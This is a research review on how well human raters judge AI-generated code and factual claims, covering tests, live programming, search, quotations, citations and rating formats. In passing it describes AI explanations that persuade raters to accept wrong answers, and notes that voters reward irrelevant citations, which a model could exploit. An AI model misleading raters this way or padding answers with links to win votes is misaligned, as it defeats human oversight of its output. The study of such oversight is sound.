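Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, studied TiCoder, a system that chooses the inputs for the user. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder asks the user about the tests, discards the programs that conflict with the answers, and then shows the rest.

Fifteen programmers from industry and academia each did three short tasks: the underscore problem, finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and finding the largest product of an increasing run of numbers. Each task came with one correct program and four faulty ones written by GPT-3.5. Participants had up to 15 minutes to say whether any program was correct and, if so, which one. Each participant did each task under a different condition, and the researchers balanced the pairings of tasks and conditions and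 randomised the order.

In the control condition, participants saw all five programs at once. In the second condition, they first saw two tests written by the model, each giving an input and a proposed output, and marked whether each test should pass or fail. In the third, they saw only the inputs and supplied the outputs themselves.

| Condition | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental workload (0–100) |
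|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.40 | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Mark tests pass or fail | 0.84 | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the expected output | 0.64 | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 0.40 to 0.84 was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the improvement from 0.40 to 0.64 and the differences in time were not. Participants reported significantly less workload in both conditions with tests.

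Participants in all three conditions could copy the programs into a Python environment and run them, so access to an interpreter can't explain the gain. What the control condition lacked was a good test. Three people in that condition failed the underscore problem, and each of them picked a different wrong program. One ran nothing. The other two wrote tests of their own, but none of these exposed the bug. On the product problem, the two who failed had run only some of the programs, chosen on a first guess about which one was right. (The raters in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment could also run code, and they too accepted many wrong programs.)

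The tests helped in more than one way, and the experiment can't fully separate them. Correct answers about the tests left three or four programs to choose from instead of five, so even a guess was more likely to be right. If the control group's mistakes were spread evenly over the four faulty programs, removing one faulty program would raise accuracy from 0.40 to 0.47, and removing two would raise it to 0.57. The shorter list therefore probably accounts for some of the gain, but not most of it. The tests also made the task clearer by providing examples. Participants without them had trouble understanding what an "increasing contiguous subsequence" was until they came up with an example themselves.

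Each figure rests on only about 15 judgments, so the true rate behind the 0.84 could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 0.95. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but it would be surprising if there were none.

### How to choose a test

TiCoder runs every test on every candidate program and prefers the tests that divide the candidates most evenly. If $G^+$ is the set of programs that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the test's score is

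$$s = \frac{\min(|G^+|, |G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|, |G^-|)}$$

With eight candidates, a test that four pass and four fail scores 1, and the user's answer removes four programs whichever way it goes. A test that seven pass and one fails scores 1/7, and will usually remove only one. A test that all eight pass scores 0, because the answer can't help to choose between them. (In the experiment itself, Fakhoury and colleagues fixed the tests in advance so that each would catch one or two of the five programs.)

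The method doesn't require knowing where the bugs are, because disagreement between the candidates shows which inputs are worth checking by hand. A rater comparing two programs could likewise look for an input on which their outputs differ. But if all the model's candidates are based on the same misreading of the task, they will agree, and every test that would reveal the misreading will score 0.

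Fakhoury and colleagues also tried the method on several hundred problems, with a simulated user who answered every question according to a reference solution. For one version of GPT-4 on the MBPP problems, the share of top-ranked programs that were correct rose from 67% to 82% after one pass-or-fail answer, and to 84% after five. The simulated user never made a mistake, so these figures are an upper limit on what the method could do with real people.

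### The cost of looking inside a program

Besides choosing an input, a rater checking a program must see what the program does with it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied an editor that shows each variable's value next to the line that sets it and updates the display whenever the code changes. Of the 17 participants, 8 had this live display, and the other 9 had the same editor with a Run button and an output panel instead. Both groups could run anything they wanted.

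Participants got five AI suggestions for each of two tasks and had ten minutes per task. One task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie, and none of the five suggestions was fully correct. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of data about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct.

On each task, 3 of the 9 people without live values failed to judge the suggestions correctly, while none of the 8 people with live values failed. On the letter-pair task, the three who failed submitted a program that handled ties wrongly and didn't notice. On the table task, the three who failed ran out of time before they had worked out which suggestions were right. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a difference that large would arise by chance fairly often in groups this small (p = 0.206),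 and the six failures came from only five people, one of whom failed both tasks.

The recordings of what participants did make the explanation more convincing than the p-value would. Without the live display, participants who wanted to see a variable's value had to decide what to print, add a print statement, run the program, and match the output to the right line of code, then repeat this for the next suggestion. If each check took half a minute, inspecting four values in each of five programs would take the full ten minutes. Three participants missed the tie problem. One never ran the code, and the other two ran a single suggestion on the supplied input. One of those two relied on an incorrect comment in the code that said it resolved ties alphabetically.

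Five of the eight participants with the live display found the problem by noticing that two pairs of letters had the same count. Only one person in the other group found it from intermediate values. On the table task, people with live values spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel that showed the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others (p = 0.02). People seem to have looked at the program's behaviour more, and read less, when looking at it became easy.

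Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that making code easier and faster to check keeps people from accepting it blindly or giving up. This fits the earlier evidence that raters who are allowed to look up facts often don't when it takes too long. Similarly, being allowed to run code helps a rater little if doing so usefully would take ten minutes and the rater has only five.

However, even an easier way of inspecting code depends on the input. The live display revealed the tie problem because the supplied string happened to contain a tie. Without one, all the intermediate values would have looked fine. TiCoder and the live display therefore reduce different kinds of effort, and a rating interface could presumably use both.

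The live group's median time on the letter-pair task was also almost four minutes longer, although this difference was not significant either. It disappeared when the researchers excluded people who had submitted a wrong answer. People who miss a bug finish early, which is another reason not to treat speed as a sign of a good rater.

### When the rater misjudges the test

A test only helps if the rater knows what the right output is. In Fakhoury and colleagues' missing-number task, one test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6. The answer is 0, because the task counts from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 correctly marked it as a pass, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. This may partly explain why supplying outputs worked less well than marking them. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it.

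*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) found that this worry is justified for a more abstract kind of test. An assertion is a line of code that states a rule a program's output should always obey, such as "every item in the result appears in both input lists". Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten functions, each with an assertion written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect assertions.

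Some of the mistakes were subtle. For a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold, the model wrote an assertion that ignored pairs of equal numbers, so it would fail when the function correctly reported that 2 and 2 are close. Adding a plain English explanation didn't help overall, and poor explanations made the programmers more confident than having no explanation did.

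Single examples seem easier to judge than general rules. In one of Fakhoury's tests, the proposed output of the underscore program for `"Hello_world"` was True, which is wrong. Everyone who was shown this test correctly marked it as a fail, and four of the five people who had to supply the output themselves correctly answered False. The two experiments used different people and problems, so the comparison is loose, but it makes sense that saying what should happen to one text is easier than checking a rule that covers every possible text.

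TiCoder removes every program that conflicts with a rater's answer, so one wrong answer removes all the correct programs. The rater can then do no better than say that none of the remaining programs is right. Fakhoury and colleagues recommend letting people skip a test when they aren't sure.

### Raters who can't read the code

A system can also treat each annotator's answer as evidence that might be wrong. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, used this approach with people who couldn't read the programs. The programs were queries in SQL, a language for getting information out of databases, and each was meant to answer a question in plain English. The language model Codex produced up to 16 candidate queries per question. The 11 annotators were students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL. They saw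 the question, a tiny made-up database and several possible answers, and picked the answer they thought was right.

One task was to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query listed the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then returned the names that appeared on both lists. Even experts can overlook this mistake when reading the query. But when the query is run on a database where Alice Jones has only a dog and Alice Smith has only a cat, it returns "Alice", and it is easy to see that this is wrong because neither student has both.

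The system searches for databases that would be informative, meaning that the likeliest candidates give different answers on them, and small enough for a person to work through. The databases in the experiment contained about eight records on average. After each response $r$ to a database $i$, the system updates the probability of each candidate program $s$ using Bayes' theorem:

$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(s) \times p(r \mid s(i))$$

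Here $p(s)$ is the probability of program $s$ before the response, $s(i)$ is the answer that $s$ gives on the database, and $p(r \mid s(i))$ is the chance of the annotator's response if that answer is right. Suppose there are two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the annotator can choose either program's answer or "none of the above". The system initially assumed that annotators knew the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random, so they would pick the right option with probability 0.8 and each wrong one with probability 0.1. If the annotator picks the second program's answer, its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.84. If the next response favours the first program, the probabilities return to 0.6 and 0.4, so a later correct response can undo a single mistake.

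This tolerance for mistakes was necessary because annotators chose the right option only 72% of the time. If each response had eliminated programs outright and mistakes were independent, a correct program would have survived three questions only 37% of the time. With the probabilistic method and an average of 2.5 annotators per question, the system's final choice was correct for 75% of the 240 questions, compared with 59% for Codex's own first choice.

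The database experts who originally wrote queries for these questions also scored 75%, because two of the researchers corrected 61 of the experts' 240 queries when making the gold labels. The researchers used their own system to make these labels, so they may have been more likely to catch the kinds of error it exposes well, and the comparison should be treated with some care. One of the original dataset's creators did agree with the corrections, though. Several involved special cases that are easy to miss when reading, such as a query for the youngest person that returned only one name when two people tied for youngest.

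The 75% also measures the whole system, including Codex's initial guesses, rather than the annotators alone. For 12% of the questions, none of the candidate programs was correct, so the annotators could not have picked a correct one.

Zhong's result shows that a rater can judge a program without understanding how it works, as long as they can tell what it should produce for a small input. Working out the correct output can still be tedious. Some annotators complained of boredom, and one question required them to add 170,115 and 50,456. Many programs, such as climate simulations and compilers, also have no small input whose correct output is obvious to a non-specialist.

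### Voting on programs that run

Most people who compare AI-written code in bulk don't get specially chosen tests. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users ask for a program, two anonymous models each write one, and the site runs both. Users can click through the web page or game, read any error messages and edit the code before they vote. The site shows the two results only when both are ready, so that users don't favour a model just for being faster. Over five months, it collected about 14,000 sessions with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two exchanges and in which the code had run.

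Zhuo and colleagues argue that people need to see code run to judge it reliably. Their main test used AI judges instead of people. They asked 15 models to predict the users' votes, first from the code alone and then with the output, error messages and screenshots added. Thirteen became more accurate, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. The other two got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%. The gains were generally largest for diagrams and games, where much of the result is visual.

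These figures measure the share of predictions that match the users' votes, and the users had seen the programs run when they voted. A judge that sees the screenshots has more of the information the users had, so it should predict their votes better even if the votes were wrong. The figures therefore don't show how running the code affects human accuracy.

In the study's one check on the human votes, two experienced programmers voted again on 470 of the comparisons, with ten minutes for each comparison. Like the original users, they ran all the code, and they agreed with those users 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. This shows that people who see the same programs running tend to prefer the same one. It doesn't show whether they would have chosen differently if they had only read the code, or which choice would have been correct. Zhuo and colleagues report no comparison between people who saw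 the code run and people who didn't.

The site's records also suggest that many users looked only briefly. Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which people interacted with a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% more than two minutes. In half a minute, a user can see whether a page loads and its main button works, but rarely has time to try an unusual input.

Running a program can add new distractions. One user asked for an event planner, tested it by creating a dummy event, and then asked for more emojis and brighter colours because the page looked boring. That preference is reasonable, but it's about taste. Someone who sees an attractive page may give too little thought to whether it saves the right date, just as a reader may be too impressed by confident prose.

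### Reviewing what coding agents write

AI coding agents now change many files at once, which makes their code harder to read and to run. In a survey of developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests when reviewing it, fewer than said they compared the result with the requirements (63%) or read through the changes (56%).

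Scientists who write code seem to run it more often, but they don't seem to test it very thoroughly. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified their descriptions of how they check AI-written code. Just over half (52.8%) described running it to see whether it worked without errors, 19.4% described reading it, and only 2.8% mentioned unit tests or a similar set of tests. A program that runs without an error message can still give a wrong answer, as the underscore example does.

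These are self-reports, so they don't show how many errors people missed. Records of actual reviews have a similar limit. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for code written by people. That could mean that the AI's code had more problems, that it was harder to understand, or that reviewers were more careful with it.

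The controlled experiments used much simpler code than an agent's change to a large system. Fakhoury's programs were a few lines long, and each test had one clear answer. An agent's change might need a database, a user account and several other services before it will run. Good tests would probably help reviewers there too, who are even less able to simulate the whole system in their heads, but someone would first have to build an environment in which the tests can run.

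### What running a program doesn't show

Two programs can give the same output for every input and still differ in quality, for example in speed or readability. Zhong's method can't choose between them because it compares only their outputs. When Ferdowsi's participants thought a program would be used again on other data, they looked for short, readable code, and the live display didn't help them find it.

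Security is even harder to judge from ordinary use. A login page that inserts whatever the user types directly into a database query works for every normal username. It fails only when someone types database code instead of a name, and a rater who doesn't know about this attack won't try it.

Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 developers to choose the better of two programs that differed in correctness, speed or security. The gold labels came from running tests, counting the processor instructions each program used, and scanning for known security flaws. The developers reported "very high" confidence in 32% of their judgments of correctness, 19% of those of security and 11% of those of speed. One reason, according to their notes, is that they could check correctness by trying the program but needed specialist knowledge to judge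 speed and security.

Judging was also slow, averaging 6.8 minutes per developer for a correctness pair and about 9 minutes for the others. Three developers judged every pair, but their majority vote still left 15% to 40% of pairs unsolved, depending on the property. The developers tended to judge correctness better than AI judges did, but speed and security worse.

Liu's gold labels suggest a partial remedy. Timing a program on a large enough input can reveal that it is slow, and a scanner can find many security flaws without running the program. Raters could see these results along with the program's output. No such tool directly measures whether the code will be easy for another programmer to change later, so raters still have to read the code to judge that.

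## Does web search make judgments of facts more accurate?

Raters can check a factual claim by looking it up, but what they find is harder to interpret than a program's output, because a web page may be wrong, out of date or about something slightly different. Giving people relevant passages or quotations raised their accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points in the clearest cases. Having people search for themselves has helped less reliably, and in one series of experiments it made them more likely to believe false news.

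### How a factual check can fail

Suppose an AI answer lists the Leaning Tower of Pisa as having nine storeys, when it has eight. To catch the error, a rater has to decide to check the number of storeys, type a query, choose a page, read the right part of it and compare it with the answer. If the rater has an independent 90% chance of getting each of the five steps right, the check works only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

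It is hard to pick the right claim to check because a wrong number looks just like a correct one. The tower example is one of the planted errors in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, whose 100 pairs of answers were only about five or eight sentences long. The researchers tried to change facts without changing the style. A rater who looked up when construction of the tower began would have found that both answers had the correct year, 1173, and learned nothing about which was better. The researchers don't report whether the people who compared these answers could search the web or how long they had, so their accuracy isn't evidence for or against search.

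The wording of a search query affects which pages appear, and even the best page may lack the necessary fact. A rater can also misread a good page. In one experiment, a participant judged the false claim that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. The passages provided mentioned only a couple of tours, but the participant still marked the claim as true.

Even after finding the right fact, a rater can misjudge whether it supports the claim. When researchers asked ChatGPT to argue against a claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, it correctly gave the number as 14 and then treated this as contradicting the claim. That mistake is easy to spot, but a tired rater could make a similar one with dates or percentages.

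### When someone else finds the evidence

The Bee Gees and Neptune examples come from an experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two Wikipedia sentences. There were five groups of 16 crowdworkers. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs; the third, a ChatGPT explanation of why the claim was true or false; the fourth, two ChatGPT explanations, one for each side; and the fifth, both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

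Accuracy was 59% with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the single explanation. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the paragraphs. On these figures alone, a manager would probably choose the explanation.

But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and separating those claims from the rest changes the picture.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
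|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Participants judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones. The figures in the last column are imprecise because each comes from only about 70 judgments, but the gap between 54% and 35% is large.

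Giving people the paragraphs along with ChatGPT's explanation didn't solve the problem of overreliance. People who had both did better than people who had only the paragraphs when ChatGPT was right and worse when it was wrong, though neither difference was statistically significant. They also took slightly longer, at 2.7 minutes per claim. Showing explanations for and against each claim reduced overreliance, but made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right.

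Whether explanations or paragraphs give higher average accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If $a$ is the share of claims it gets right, the two are equal when

$$0.87a + 0.35(1-a) = 0.79a + 0.54(1-a),$$

which gives $a \approx 0.70$. Si and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 from mid-2023, and current models are much more accurate. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same rates would give people 84% accuracy with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. They would still accept 65% of its mistakes, compared with 46% if they had only the paragraphs. (This assumes the rates would stay the same with a better model, which is doubtful, because its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot.)

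In preference judgments, the same sort of model may write both the answer and the explanation used to check it. If a model's answer includes the false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the explanation may repeat the error when a rater asks for a check. Explanations would then be least reliable for the wrong answers that raters most need to catch.

A retrieval program chose the paragraphs in this experiment, so participants only had to read and compare them, not search the open web. In 81.5% of cases, the ten paragraphs contained everything needed to judge the claim. They totaled nearly 1,900 words, which would take about seven or eight minutes to read. Participants took two and a half minutes, so they must have skimmed, with the help of highlighted keywords. When participants had both kinds of help and were wrong even though ChatGPT was right, 38.1% of their errors came from misreading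 the evidence and 28.6% from having too little of it.

### Quotations without a verdict

In the most realistic test of search assistance, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from real answers by Google's chatbot, then called Bard. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. Crowdworkers then judged the same sentences and could search the web as they wished. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six of them was right 80.6%.

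The researchers also built an AI fact-checker, which was right 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and counted how often the usable verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the least agreement, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. People could therefore contribute most on these sentences, so the researchers tested which parts of the AI's work would help them.

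They compared nine kinds of help with no help, using separate groups that averaged 72 people. The results below are for three of the ten groups. The last figure is calculated from the others.

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
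| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing people quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people trust the AI too much, as in Si's experiment, even though the interface repeatedly warned them that it could be misleading.

The table shows the benefit of having someone else search and select the useful parts, not the benefit of web access, since raters in every group could search for themselves. Search results alone raised accuracy only from 67.3% to 68.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for code were similar, in that people who could already run programs became more accurate when they also received a well-chosen test.

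The six-point gain from quotations could be luck. It was the only significant improvement among nine kinds of help (p = 0.023), and with nine attempts there is roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would do this well by luck. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for raters who scored at least 80%, accuracy was 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without, a difference in the same direction but not significant. The bonus made little difference to overall accuracy, so low motivation probably wasn't the main problem for these raters.

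In a later round with the same pool of raters, the benefit of quotations disappeared. Unassisted raters were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. Showing raters the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help. It seems that quotations mainly made up for search skills the raters hadn't yet learned, and that once they had learned them, seeing the AI's verdict could only mislead them.

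Checking was also slow, with raters averaging roughly two to five minutes per sentence, depending on the round. At that pace, checking a fifteen-sentence answer would take at least half an hour, far longer than the pay in Hosking's experiment covered.

### Citations as evidence and as decoration

Many AI systems now search the web themselves and add links to their answers. A link can save the rater from finding a source, but only if the rater opens it. An unopened link makes the answer look well researched whether or not the page supports it.

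In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The d′ values below are calculated from the average rates of agreement.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ |
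|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The values are negative because the questions were unusually hard, and they mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, reversing most of that drop. This is unfortunate because most AI answers that cite sources also include an explanation.

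Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any of the linked sources, and the group as a whole opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had any. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT opened sources at a rate of 63.8%. People who know that someone is studying how they check an answer may check it more carefully than they would at home.

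When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to open sources, so part of this difference may be because those who did were already more careful. Even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, people who opened them still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

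Participants' comments show that they used links both to check answers and as a sign of credibility. Forty-five people wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it. But some found answers more credible simply because they had sources, and 29 had rejected answers because they had none. Judging answers by whether they have links would favor a model that attaches irrelevant links to everything.

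The volunteers' votes on web-search answers suggest that this could happen, because they favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. To classify the citations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and check each claim against the page cited for it. Citations to pages that contradicted the claim had no significant association with whether an answer won or lost. Some of the "irrelevant" citations led to pages on the right topic, but the claim went slightly beyond what the page said. A voter who opened one of these pages and glanced at the title would probably have been satisfied.

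These are correlations. The researchers didn't add or remove citations to see whether votes changed, and answers with many citations may be better in ways they didn't measure. The sources voters prefer also may not be the most reliable ones. Answers that cited community blogs and social media did slightly better with voters, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too long and general for the question, or too old when it was about recent events.

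Raters can catch some wrong answers without any source. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time, and with the other wrong answers that came with explanations 83.3% of the time. In Si's experiment, contradictions accounted for 40.7% of the cases in which people given only an explanation judged correctly even though it was wrong. A rater should therefore read an answer closely before searching, although this won't catch a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the answer.

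### When searching increases belief in false news

People who choose their own queries can find evidence for things that aren't true. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans rated popular news articles as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict was the gold label. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often people rated an article as true when asked to search online.

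| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles, same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3. The same articles 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in all five experiments. In experiments 1 and 5, it increased belief in true articles by slightly more, so people seem largely to have become more willing to believe any article. In experiments 2 to 4, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again, and belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones, though the rises for true articles in experiments 2 and 4 were not statistically significant. Part of the change may come from people who couldn't decide at first and then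 made up their minds. But some people abandoned correct judgments. In experiment 2, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false.

Unreliable search results may explain why searching can increase belief in false articles. In Experiment 5, a browser extension recorded people's queries and the first ten Google results. Among people who searched about false articles, 38% got at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers didn't assign search results at random, so people who got unreliable results may have differed in other ways too.

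The wording of a query strongly affected whether it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. The gap remained wide (57% against 18%) after the researchers removed the original article from the results. For a false story claiming that the US faced an "engineered famine", 63% of searches that included the full phrase returned at least one unreliable site, while searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned none. Reliable publications don't use the full phrase, so a search for it mostly finds pages by people who believe the story.

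*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. After 104 people searched the internet, their average rating of the credibility of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had been fairly sceptical to start with, so they may have searched for reasons to doubt the videos. The ratings also cover only misleading videos, so the drop could mean that people became more suspicious of everything, rather than better at recognising falsehoods. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that searching always increases belief in falsehoods.

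Many AI errors are probably easier to check by web search than false news is. If a model gives a made-up date for a treaty, a network of websites is unlikely to be repeating it, and a search for the treaty will usually return the right date. The risk is greater when the model learned a false claim from the web, because the rater can find the same pages and be misled by them. Pasting the model's sentence into the search box makes finding those pages more likely. A neutral query, such as "Leaning Tower of Pisa number of storeys", is safer because it doesn't contain the answer the rater is checking.

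### Does search help AI judges?

Developers also use language models as judges and can give them the same tools as human raters. The researchers who planted errors in answers about subjects like the Leaning Tower tested whether web search helped GPT-4o find them. Their system had the model list the facts in each answer, rewrite each one to make sense by itself, search the web for it and decide whether the results supported it. The model then used these findings to choose between the two answers.

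This procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% when the model had a simple instruction to pick the better text. But a more elaborate instruction, which included having the model write its own answer first, already gave 78% without search, and adding the procedure raised this only to 80%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require the web. Human annotators were 76.83% accurate, slightly below both results with the full procedure, but that figure excludes the pairs they called ties.

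Running code made a bigger difference on competition-level programming problems. Without tools, GPT-4o with the elaborate instruction picked the correct program 38% of the time, well below chance. The wrong programs came from GPT-4, and the researchers suggest the judges may have favoured code that resembled their own. With the system for running code, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 72%. On easy programming problems, which the judges already handled very well, adding the tool lowered accuracy by up to 9 points.

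GPT-4o didn't noticeably improve when the researchers gave it a search tool and a code interpreter without the step-by-step procedure. People and models fail for different reasons, so this result is only a loose guide to human raters. But Jain's raters could also search freely, and they became more accurate when part of the procedure was done for them. Adding a search box to a rating page may help much less than giving raters a short list of claims to check and some relevant quotations.

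### Questions that search can't answer

Some answers aren't on any web page, so a rater has to work them out. GPQA, a test by Rein and colleagues, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists designed to be "Google-proof". According to a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65% right.

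Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If we suppose that people either know an answer or guess at random, the share $k$ that they know satisfies

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = \text{accuracy}.$$

This gives 12% for the non-experts and 53% for the experts. The web didn't come close to replacing the experts' training.

We can't tell from these figures how much the web helped, because they include no group of non-experts without it. The writers also designed the questions to be hard even for people who could search. Most claims in an ordinary AI answer are much easier to look up.

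But AI systems increasingly write answers of this harder kind. For example, a non-specialist checking an answer that predicts the product of a five-step chemical synthesis could find a page about every reagent and still not know whether the third step works on this particular molecule. Search raises the ceiling of a rater's speed–accuracy curve only as far as the rater can understand and combine what they find. Even the experts got about a third of the GPQA questions wrong, so a single specialist's judgment would be a poor gold label for answers like these.

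## Is it better to compare two answers or to rate each alone?

Raters can judge answers by pairwise comparison, choosing the better of two answers, or by absolute rating, scoring one answer on a fixed scale or marking it correct or incorrect. People usually compare faster than they score, and they tend to agree somewhat more when comparing. But the better of two answers can still be wrong, so comparisons are a poor way to find out whether a particular answer is correct.

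### Why choosing should be easier than judging

Signal detection theory predicts that a rater will make fewer mistakes when choosing between a right and a wrong answer than when judging a single answer. In its model, the rater's impressions of wrong answers average 0, those of right answers average d′, and both have a standard deviation of 1.

An unbiased rater accepts any answer whose impression is above d′/2, midway between the two averages. They accept a right answer with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. By symmetry, they reject a wrong answer equally often, so their accuracy is also Φ(d′/2).

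A rater who sees one right and one wrong answer side by side picks the one that leaves the better impression. The difference between the two impressions has mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, and the rater picks the right answer with probability Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | Judging one answer | Choosing between a right and a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
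| 1.28 | 74% | 82% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% |

Within each row, the rater is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experiment that found 74% accuracy for single answers and 82% for pairs would therefore be no evidence that comparing improves judgment. A researcher can put the two on the same scale by converting pairwise accuracy to sensitivity with d′ = √2 × z(accuracy).

The extra eight points at d′ = 1.28 come from comparing the rater's impressions of both answers without rounding them. If the rater instead marks each answer as correct or incorrect, the right answer gets the better mark in 55% of pairs and the wrong one does in 7%. Both answers get the same mark in the rest, and picking a winner by coin toss in those pairs brings overall accuracy back to 74%.

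In principle, a finer scale could recover the lost points. A rater who could write down each impression exactly would give the right answer the higher score 82% of the time. But people's standards drift, so the same answer may get a 5 in the morning and a 4 in the afternoon. If this drift adds as much random variation to each score as the impressions already had, accuracy falls to 74% again. A direct comparison avoids this problem because the rater applies the same standard to both answers.

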